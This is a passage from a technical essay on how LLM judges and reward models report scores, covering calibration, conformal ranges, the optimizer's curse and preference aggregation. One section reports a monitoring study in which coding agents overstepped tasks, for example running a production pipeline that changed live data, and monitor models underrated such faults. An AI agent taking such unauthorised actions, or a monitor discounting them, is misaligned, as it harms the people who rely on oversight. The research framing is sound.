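TrustJudge also reduced failures of transitivity, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, or rates A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. The share of five-answer groups with such a failure fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. The gain came from how TrustJudge combined the judge's results for each pair, not from the mean score. The baseline showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed, whereas TrustJudge added the probabilities from both orders and chose the most probable verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that combining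 the probabilities before choosing a verdict also improved accuracy, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model could declare ties.

A judge can be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The share of Llama-3.1-70B's pairwise verdicts that matched the reference answers rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%. Some evidence suggests that the finer scores help in training, however. Wang, Song and colleagues used judges' scores to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs. The trained model won 24.16% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with TrustJudge scores and 20.93% with five-point scores. These comparisons tend to favor longer answers, and correcting for length narrowed the gap, with win rates of 20.52% and 19.13%.

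### Sending the whole distribution

If both numbers lose information, the judge can send its probabilities instead. JudgeMoE does this with six small judges. For each answer, a trained network assigns every judge a weight. JudgeMoE then raises each judge's distribution to a power that depends on its weight, multiplies the six results, and takes the mean only at the end.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of this system with different inputs and measured how closely each version's ranking of answers matched humans' ranking, using Spearman correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The average correlation over ten combinations of dataset and scale was 0.263 when the inputs were the judges' most likely scores, 0.310 with the means, and 0.367 with both. It was 0.375 with full distributions and 0.383 with distributions plus summary figures such as entropy.

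Two numbers per judge therefore did nearly as well as the full distribution. The worked example suggests that this is because the mean shows on which side of the most likely score the rest of the probability lies. If the most likely score is 4, for instance, the mean could be 4.45 or 2.65. These results come from a trained system that weighs six judges against each other, so they do not show how much the second number would help with only one judge.

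Better inputs also cannot remove mistakes that the judges share. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.78. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of a plain average of m judges has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If six judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.78, the error variance of their average score is about 0.82σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single judge. The five extra judges therefore remove less than a fifth of the error variance. They would remove five-sixths of it if the errors were uncorrelated.

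Multiplying distributions can also let one judge outweigh the others if it gives the right score a probability near zero. On translation quality with a 1–5 scale, JudgeMoE's correlation with human scores was 0.038, while the best single judge's was 0.141. After Liu and colleagues cut the pool to two judges and retrained the system, its correlation rose to 0.165. They recommend testing on labelled data whether to use the full pool, part of it or one judge. This is sensible because JudgeMoE's average lead over the best single judge on the original ten combinations was within the margin of error.

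### Reading the judge's activations

The score distribution is itself a summary of what the model has computed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looked for information that is present inside a judge but missing from its score. The study used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the median of their ratings served as the correct answer.

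The judges were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open-weight models with about 27 billion parameters each. They scored each criterion separately and without written reasoning. The software used the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" to calculate a mean score, then reported it rounded to a whole number. It also saved the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally, at the last token before the score. Gemma 3 has 5,376 of these in each layer.

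Single activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Run the activations from layer 53, near the output of both models, through an existing autoencoder. For Gemma 3 it has 16,384 features, of which at most 152 were ever active for a given criterion.
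2. Divide 1,280 training summaries into those that experts rated 4 or 5 and those they rated 1 to 3.
3. Keep the features that are active disproportionately often in one group, by more than a minimum effect size and with a statistical test at the 5% level. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma 3. With the expert ratings shuffled, it left only 2 to 5 on average.
4. Fit a *probe*, a simple regression that predicts the expert rating from these features, and test it on the other 320 summaries.

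The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. The middle column for each judge in the table shows the result of a control regression that uses only the judge's five score probabilities.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: reported score | Gemma 3: regression on probabilities | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: reported score | Qwen 3.5: regression on probabilities | Qwen 3.5: probe |
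|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the reported score did in seven of eight cases, although the two differences for relevance are small enough to be noise.

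The probes learned from expert ratings and the judges did not, so a probe might win simply by learning how experts use the scale. For fluency, this is mostly what happened. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, while Gemma 3 usually scored them lower, perhaps because its instructions penalised formatting problems and the summaries are all in lower case. Its unrounded scores still ranked the summaries modestly in line with the experts (a rank correlation of 0.25), so they had some resolution despite very poor calibration. The control, which can learn the experts' scale but has no access to the activations, raised agreement from −0.419 to 0.380, about four-fifths of the way to the probe's 0.558.

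The coherence results are better evidence of lost information, even though the gap is smaller. Both probes reached 0.68, and learning the scale cannot explain that gain, because the control barely improved on Gemma 3's reported score and made Qwen 3.5's worse.

The reported score beat the probe in only one case, Gemma 3 on consistency, by 0.082. The data processing inequality allows this, even though the score is computed from the activations, because it limits only the best possible use of them. A probe fitted to 1,280 examples, only 125 of them with low consistency ratings, may fall short of that. The probe also reads only layer 53 at one token, while later layers can still draw on the rest of the text to produce the score. A designer should therefore test a probe against the plain score before replacing one with the other.

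Haldar and colleagues also considered whether the probe might have detected which system wrote a summary instead of the summary's quality, since the same articles and summarisation systems appeared in both training and test data. A regression on surface features such as length, punctuation and repetition reached at most 0.138, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it. The study also does not show that the judge uses the selected features to produce its score. For Gemma 3, a probe on all 5,376 raw activations did about as well, with 0.679 for coherence and 0.581 for fluency, so the autoencoder was not essential to the result.

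Girrbach and colleagues tested probes and two methods that need no training on a wider range of tasks. The two methods were the mean score and the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether an answer is good. Both of these usually matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores at picking the better of two answers, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The probability of "yes" did worse at matching graded human ratings because it was mostly close to 0 or 1, which also matters for thresholds in safety filters. Probes were most useful where the output probabilities failed. For example, Prometheus-v2, a model fine-tuned for judging, did not follow the prompts for the other two methods, but a probe on its activations recovered a usable signal.

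### When only text is available

These methods depend on access that many commercial interfaces don't provide. Many return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, and they rarely expose activations. A probe therefore usually requires an open-weight judge, and it also needs expert ratings for training. A mean computed from only the 20 most likely tokens can be distorted, because those tokens do not cover the full distribution over a 100-point scale.

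A designer who receives only text can ask for the score several times and average the results. Each sample requires a separate call, and the average is noisy. For the answer with 55% on 4 and 45% on 1, the standard deviation of a single sampled score is about 1.5. The average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.47, which is enough to tell this answer from the one with a mean of 4.45 but not to rank two similar answers. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes more than 200 samples.

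When a judge reasons before scoring, sampling has one advantage over reading the score probabilities after a single explanation. Each call produces a new explanation, so the average score reflects the different conclusions the judge might reach.

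## Calibrating a score and reusing it on a new task

A publisher that requires an 80% chance that an answer is complete cannot use a judge's mean score of 3.7 until it knows how often answers with that score are complete. To find out, a designer collects *labels*, which record whether each scored answer was complete, and fits a function g that turns scores into probabilities. The main methods differ in how flexible g is, and so in how many labels they need.

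### From score to probability

*Temperature scaling* is for a judge that already reports a probability s. It adjusts one number, the temperature T:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Here logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is its inverse. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which suits an overconfident judge. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move any other score across 0.5, so it cannot correct a judge that gives 0.7 to answers that are right 40% of the time.

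*Platt scaling* can, because it adds a shift b:

g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −1.1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25. A designer can also use a score such as 3.7 directly in place of logit(s). For both methods, software chooses the values that minimise the *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that g assigned to the actual outcome.

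*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It minimises

Σ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², subject to g(sᵢ) ≤ g(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ

where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answers scored 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out wrong, right, wrong and right. The middle two are out of order, so the method averages them, and the four probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 0 and the 1 each rest on a single answer, which is why isotonic regression needs many labels.

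No calibration method has a fixed minimum number of labels. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) studied how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need with older kinds of classifier. A common rule of thumb for isotonic regression is about a thousand labels. Temperature scaling fits only one number and can help with as few as sixteen labels. Platt scaling fits two, and it goes wrong if nearly all the labels are the same, because the data then contain little information about the slope a.

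### Why good ranking is no evidence of calibration

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If g is strictly increasing, calibration keeps all scores in the same order, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer has the same result as before and AUROC cannot change. This holds for temperature scaling, and for Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties.

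A judge that gives 0.98 to every wrong answer and 0.99 to every right one has a perfect AUROC, but a system that uses those scores as probabilities will treat every wrong answer as almost certainly right. Calibrating the scores with a single increasing function doesn't help a system that only picks the highest-scoring answer.

### An audit of corrections moved between tasks

Labels are expensive, so a designer who has calibrated a judge on maths answers may want to reuse the correction on summaries. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well this works with thirteen judges and eight tasks, including maths, coding, reading comprehension and summarisation. Two small language models each wrote 40 answers per task. The judges saw a reference answer and rated the correctness of the model's answer from 0 to 1.

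A *transfer* takes one judge from one task to another. The primary transfers used eight judges of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and eight tasks, which gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448. Four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, and repeating the primary transfers with the second answer-writing model added 448, for a total of 1,176. In each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted the correction on 24 answers from the old task and tested it on 24 from the new one. The other 16 answers from the new task were available for fitting a fresh correction.

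The table shows results for the primary transfers. A lower Brier score (average squared error) is better, and the last column shows the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | one other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | one other task | 0.336 | 33% |
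| Temperature scaling | one other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

The drop from 34% for Platt scaling with labels from another task to 9% for temperature scaling with labels from the new task reflects a change in both the method and the labels. Switching to temperature scaling while still using labels from another task already lowers the figure to 13%. Labels from the new task matter much more for Platt scaling, probably because its shift b depends on how often answers were right on the old task. A shift learned on a task where 90% of answers are right will give misleading scores on a task where 30% are.

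A judge that always outputs 0.5 provides no information and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The raw scores did far worse than this, and the best correction did only slightly better. Much of the gain from temperature scaling may come simply from pulling extreme scores towards 0.5.

Borrowed calibration helped better judges less and hurt them more. For the 7–9 billion group, borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling on 16 local labels lowered it to 0.180 and made no transfer worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one model, and most of the evidence comes from judges much weaker than those a developer would choose today. Results for single transfers are also very noisy because each task has only 40 answers. The 95% intervals for the two headline figures are 18% to 48% and 0% to 24%.

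Afrin and Shihab mainly asked whether a designer could predict a bad transfer from the gap in accuracy between the two tasks. The gap was a weak predictor. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 with the second answer-writing model. They also derived a test that uses the gap to prove that a borrowed correction has failed. Even with 1,024 labels from the new task, the test detected only 13% of bad corrections, so buying sixteen labels for temperature scaling is a better use of the money.

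### What labels add that scores cannot

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task, unless it makes further assumptions. Imagine two worlds in which every case on the new task looks the same and gets the same score. In world A, a quarter of the answers are right, and in world B three quarters are. Without labels, the data in the two worlds are identical, so any method must output the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B. The two errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

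If the designer assumes that answers that look alike are equally likely to be right on both tasks, they can calibrate the score for the new task by giving more weight to old examples that resemble new ones, a technique called *importance weighting*. This worked in simulations designed to satisfy the assumption. It changed nothing on the real tasks because hardly any old examples resembled the new ones, and a simple classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly.

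### Better probabilities, worse decisions

An imperfect correction can bring probabilities closer to the truth and still move them to the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to a group of answers of which 60% are right, and a correction fitted on another task changes this to 0.45. The Brier score improves from 0.39 to 0.26, but a system that accepts answers at 0.5 or more now rejects the whole group. If the penalty is 1 for each wrong acceptance and 0.5 for each rejection, the average penalty per answer rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

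Afrin and Shihab found this pattern with the same cut-off and the same cost for rejection. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost from 0.507 to 0.728. The 0.728 is puzzling, because rejecting 63% of answers costs 0.315 and, if a wrong acceptance costs 1, the remaining 37% can add at most 0.37, for a total of 0.685. An increase is plausible, but its size needs checking. In any case, a designer should test a correction on the consumer's costs as well as on the Brier score.

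### Correcting groups of answers separately

Calibrating with a single function of the score gives all answers with the same score the same probability. Multicalibration can give them different probabilities, because it requires the probabilities to match how often answers are correct within many subgroups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) applied it to answers by the model Qwen3-8B. The starting score was the model's own probability that its answer was true. Some groups were topics, and others came from ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. The algorithm finds the group and score level with the largest error, replaces the score there with the observed frequency of correct answers, and repeats.

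Grouping answers by their reasoning revealed errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But answers whose reasoning weighed several plausible options were right 50.0% of the time, while the others were right 90.6% of the time. On four benchmarks, correcting for both topic and reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topic alone. Such a correction can also change the ranking, because two answers with the same score may get different probabilities. A consumer that receives only "0.76" cannot make this correction, so the component that can read the reasoning must apply it before sending the score.

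Fedorova and colleagues then applied each predictor to the other three benchmarks without new labels. Ordinary correction without groups did worse than the raw scores in five of the twelve cases, and correction with topic groups did worse in three. Correction with reasoning groups did worse in only one, with or without topics. This may be because an expression of doubt means much the same in trivia as in law, while topics fitted on one benchmark may not fit another.

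All the failures involved PopQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the model answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 62% to 83% on the other sets. Applying the ordinary correction fitted on PopQA to MMLU's exam questions worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.439. But applying the one fitted on TriviaQA to PopQA improved the score from 0.382 to 0.242, despite a 41-point difference in accuracy between the two sets. This fits the audit's finding that the accuracy gap is a poor guide to whether a correction will transfer.

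### Moving a threshold

The same problem arises when a designer skips probabilities and moves a cut-off directly to a new task. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested models that pick a label from a menu and should answer "none" if the right label is missing. For each task, it used 80 pairs of examples to set a cut-off on the "none" score, with the aim of rejecting no more than 5% of menus that contained the right label.

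For one model, Jev, the threshold set on encyclopedia entries was 0.06. On a task about emotions, this threshold caught 92.2% of menus without the right label but also rejected 69.3% of menus that had it. The threshold set on the emotion task was 1.00, which no score can exceed, so Jev never rejected anything on any task with it. A new threshold set with 80 pairs from a news task caught 82.5% of the menus without the right label on that task and rejected 3.3% of those that had it. Using labels from the same task doesn't guarantee that false rejections stay within the 5% target, since both models tested exceeded it on the encyclopedia task with thresholds set on that task.

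### Judges with different severity

Replacing the judge can make a threshold as unreliable as changing the task can. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate 2,904 records of coding agents at work for severity, from 1 to 10. The researchers had planted a fault in each record, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Two of the published cases show how far judges can differ with the same rubric. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data. In the second, an agent committed a website token that is public by design.

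| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A system that alerts a person at 7 or above would raise no alerts with Opus 4.8 as the judge, one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two with GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 gave the first case a 2. It had noticed the violation but discounted it because the run succeeded and the system was internal. A consumer could question that reason if it received more than the score. Subtracting a fixed amount from a severe judge's scores would not fix such differences, because some judges score mild faults too high and serious ones too low, and a judge's average error can vary by up to 0.9 points between types of fault.

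The best judge also depends on how the scores are used. Opus 4.8 ranked the records best, with a 0.90 correlation to the reference, which suits a team that reads the fifty worst records. GPT-5.5 came closest to the reference scores, with an average error of 0.90 points, which matters more when scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

Averaging different judges helped more than asking one judge repeatedly, because repetition reduces a judge's random variation but not its consistent errors. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85. Errors offset each other less among models from the same company, and those of some Claude models had a correlation of 0.78. Similar judges may still add something, since *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports a log loss of 0.0157 from calibrating and pooling 38 judges, compared with 0.0185 for one judge from each of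 nine families.

Apollo Research produced its reference scores using other language models that had been told which fault was planted. The researchers checked 100 of the results and agreed with 99, but judges that share the reference models' tendencies may still look better than they are. The disagreements between judges do not depend on the reference scores.

### Sending a range

Another option is to send a range that contains the human rating with a stated probability. *Conformal prediction* builds such ranges from a judge's past errors. In its simplest form, the designer does the following:

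1. Collect n answers that have both a judge's score and a human rating, and compute the absolute error for each.
2. Choose a permitted miss rate α, for example 0.1, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new answer with score ŷ, send the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 answers and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 1.2, a score of 3.5 becomes the range 2.3 to 4.7. The method assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. The errors can have any distribution. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error.

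That 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage could be 99% on easy answers and 60% on hard ones. Even the average isn't guaranteed on a new task. The range is also for the score a human rater would give, so it reflects the raters' mistakes.

In the simple version every range has the same width, so the consumer can't tell from it which judgments are doubtful. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore tested nine versions in which the width can depend on the judge's score distribution. With GPT-4o mini judging news summaries, one of the best versions produced ranges averaging 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 for coherence, each covering about 90% of human ratings. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a width of 4 points, so the coherence ranges exclude little.

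On four reasoning datasets of about 200 answers each, the same version covered only 84% to 86%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall, but the guarantee holds on average for any sample size. A shortfall across 30 random splits therefore suggests that some step in the fitting broke the guarantee's conditions. Rounding the ends of the ranges to possible ratings raised coverage to between 87% and 90%.

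The midpoint of the range can also replace the score. For fluency, this cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.9 to 0.44. Most of the improvement came from correcting the scale, since the midpoint's rank correlation with human ratings (0.33) was barely higher than that of the judge's mean score (0.32).

A range is useful to a consumer that sends doubtful cases to a person. It is less useful to the publisher that loses 4 points for every answer rated 1, because "2.3 to 4.7 with 90% coverage" does not give the probability of a 1. The coverage guarantee also does not hold for answers that the consumer selects because of their scores, such as the highest-scoring of several drafts.

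### The optimizer's curse

Suppose four answers are equally good, and a judge scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the four will be 1.03 too high on average, because a system that picks the highest score tends to pick an answer with a positive error. The average excess is 0.85 with three answers and 1.77 with sixteen. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

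The excess shrinks when the options differ in quality, because the best one then often wins on merit. It falls to 0.54 if each of three options is one unit better than the next, and to 0.07 if the gaps are three units. These values come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who originally reported 0.22 for one-unit gaps. The curse matters for any system that picks the highest-scoring draft and then compares its score with a threshold. If the designer set the threshold using single answers, too many poor drafts will pass.

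The remedy is to replace each score with the expected quality given the evidence. Let D be all the evidence, including every score, and let μᵢ be the true quality of answer i. If the reported value is

Vᵢ = E[μᵢ | D]

and the system chooses a winner w using only D, then E[μ_w | D] = V_w, so the winner is on average exactly as good as reported. The choice adds no evidence that the values did not already include. An ordinary unbiased score has a different property, that its average is right for an answer of given quality, and this does not survive picking the maximum.

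With normal errors, the expected quality has a simple form. Let m be the average quality of answers, s² the variance of their quality and e² the variance of the judge's error. For an answer with score v,

E[μ | v] = m + (v − m) · s² / (s² + e²)

If all answers are equally good, s² is 0 and the formula shrinks every value to m, which removes the top score's apparent advantage. If s² and e² are both 1, the highest of four scores is on average 1.46 above m, and the formula halves this to 0.73.

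Shrinking scores changes their values, but it can change which answer wins only when the scores have different error variances. Suppose m is 3, one answer gets 4.6 from a judge whose scores should have a weight of 0.25, and another gets 4.4 from a judge whose scores should have a weight of 0.75. The expected qualities are 3.4 and 4.05, so the second answer is the better choice, but a consumer that receives only 4.6 and 4.4 will pick the first.

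Avoiding the curse this way depends on the values being true expectations. Values calibrated on another task may not be, so the curse can return. Calibrating each score separately may also be inadequate, because it ignores the scores of rival answers to the same question, which can indicate how difficult the question is.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test set. After many rounds on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

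Shrinking worked well for single rounds. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was on average 5.0 points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the true figure afterwards. Over whole runs, however, accepting rewrites by their shrunken values did no better than keeping whichever scored highest. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

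## What a reward model keeps from human preferences

A reward model learns its scores from choices between pairs of answers, so the scores can contain only the information in those choices. The algorithm that trains a policy on the scores may then discard some of that information.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple picture of how people choose, which Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, set out in a general form. A rater's impression of an answer is its true reward plus random noise, r + ε, and the rater picks the answer that makes the better impression. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale has a logistic distribution, so

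P(A preferred to B) = P(ε_B − ε_A < r_A − r_B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), as before.

Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. If a rater preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that pair is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is 0.31 if the model puts w ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts w behind by 1. Now suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefer A. With d for the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss is

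−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Its derivative is σ(d) − p, which is zero when

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap between the two rewards is therefore the log-odds of a vote.

### What the choices determine

The training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 2.1 for an answer about painkillers can't be compared with a 2.1 for an answer about tax. The preferences don't constrain the overall level of rewards for each prompt, which comes from the network's design and training procedure.

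This matters to any system that applies one cut-off to raw rewards, for example by dropping every training answer that scores below 2. Comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt is safer. The data can also leave gaps within a prompt. If raters compared A with B and C with D, no comparison links the two pairs, so the reward of A relative to C depends on how the network generalises.

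Reward scores are measured in units of the raters' noise. Liu, Lu and Sun multiply the gap between two answers' scores by a factor for each rater's reliability, so a rater with factor 2 and a gap of 0.5 is as likely to prefer the higher-scored answer as a rater with factor 1 and a gap of 1. An ordinary reward model has no such factor, so a small gap may mean that the answers are similar or that the raters were careless.

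### How disagreement disappears

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% find A harmful. The gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the same as if every rater were 60% sure that A was better. With split raters, showing A harms a large minority, so a system using the score might do better to find out who is asking first. If every rater were instead 60% sure, A would be slightly more likely than B to be the better choice for everyone. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) note in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a preference probability can describe either a share of annotators or one person's uncertainty, and they argue for reading it as uncertainty. But the training data are usually votes, so the probability the model has learned is a share of annotators.

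The strength of the preferences is lost too. If A is worth 1 more than B to the 60% and 10 less to the 40%, its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, yet the reward model ranks A first. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes, since response time carries information about how strong a preference is. The paper also describes adapting to a new person from binary choices alone as impossible, but its proof covers only a simple one-layer transformer. Under the paper's Bradley–Terry assumption, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, so ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's rewards from enough choices, but pooled data rarely contain that many from one person.

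The general result behind these examples comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that averages how often an answer beats each of the alternatives:

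BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three drafts A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, so B gets the highest reward even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have won. Raters can also benefit from misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Here the majority could make A win by falsely ranking C above B.

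The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no algorithm given only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. But the ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Ordinary carelessness is therefore much less damaging than systematic disagreement about particular answers. Average value is also not always the better target, because it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

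In one dataset, raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves, without being told which was which, scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Training on the harmlessness half alone cut this to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer.

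Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model on both halves to output a distribution of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the average of the distribution gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, and ranking them by its lowest percentile gave 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. So the spread of the distribution contained information about the conflict that the average lost.

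### Separate rewards for separate groups

Another remedy is to learn several reward functions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model each choice as a mixture:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k · σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

Each r_k is the reward function of one group, and a small network called a router sets the weights w_k from the prompt. Shen and colleagues prove that when the groups differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that training cannot remove. For one pair of responses, however, a single reward gap of 0.405 predicts the 60% vote exactly. The error must therefore be relative to a model that is given the rater's group, and a mixture helps only if something indicates which group applies.

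In the experiments, this information came from a line of text stating what the user cared about, such as clarity or humour. With its router trained on 50 such examples per attribute, MiCRo predicted 82.2% of choices correctly on the RPR dataset, compared with 65.9% for a single reward. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the figures were 78.3% and 76.3%.

The large gain on RPR is partly due to the training data, which left out pairs where all attributes favoured the same answer. When both methods were trained on a large general collection of preferences instead, they scored 81.1% and 80.0% on RPR. Also, the "groups" here are attributes of answers, so the results provide little evidence about differences between people.

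Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for such differences directly. They gave user u the reward

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

where e(x, y) is the list of numbers that an existing reward model computes for answer y to prompt x, and V contains a few directions in which answers can be better or worse. The weights w̄ are common to all users, and δ_u is user u's personal departure from them. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

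The method worked on artificial users built to have different preferences, where one shared direction predicted 52.2% of choices and each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. It found no such differences among real people in Community Alignment, a dataset of individual users' preferences. Removing the personal terms from a model of 200 users changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though half the users had supplied at least 225 pairs. For new users, a personal term fitted to five choices was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights alone.

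On PRISM, which has far fewer pairs per person, a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than another user's. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method would probably have found strong and consistent differences of that kind. It could have missed weaker differences, or ones that the existing reward model no longer represents.

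These results suggest that it is better to record the context when people label the data. A designer who stores each rater's instructions, group and reasons can later use them to split the rewards, whereas trying to infer the split from the choices alone may fail.

### The case for a single reward

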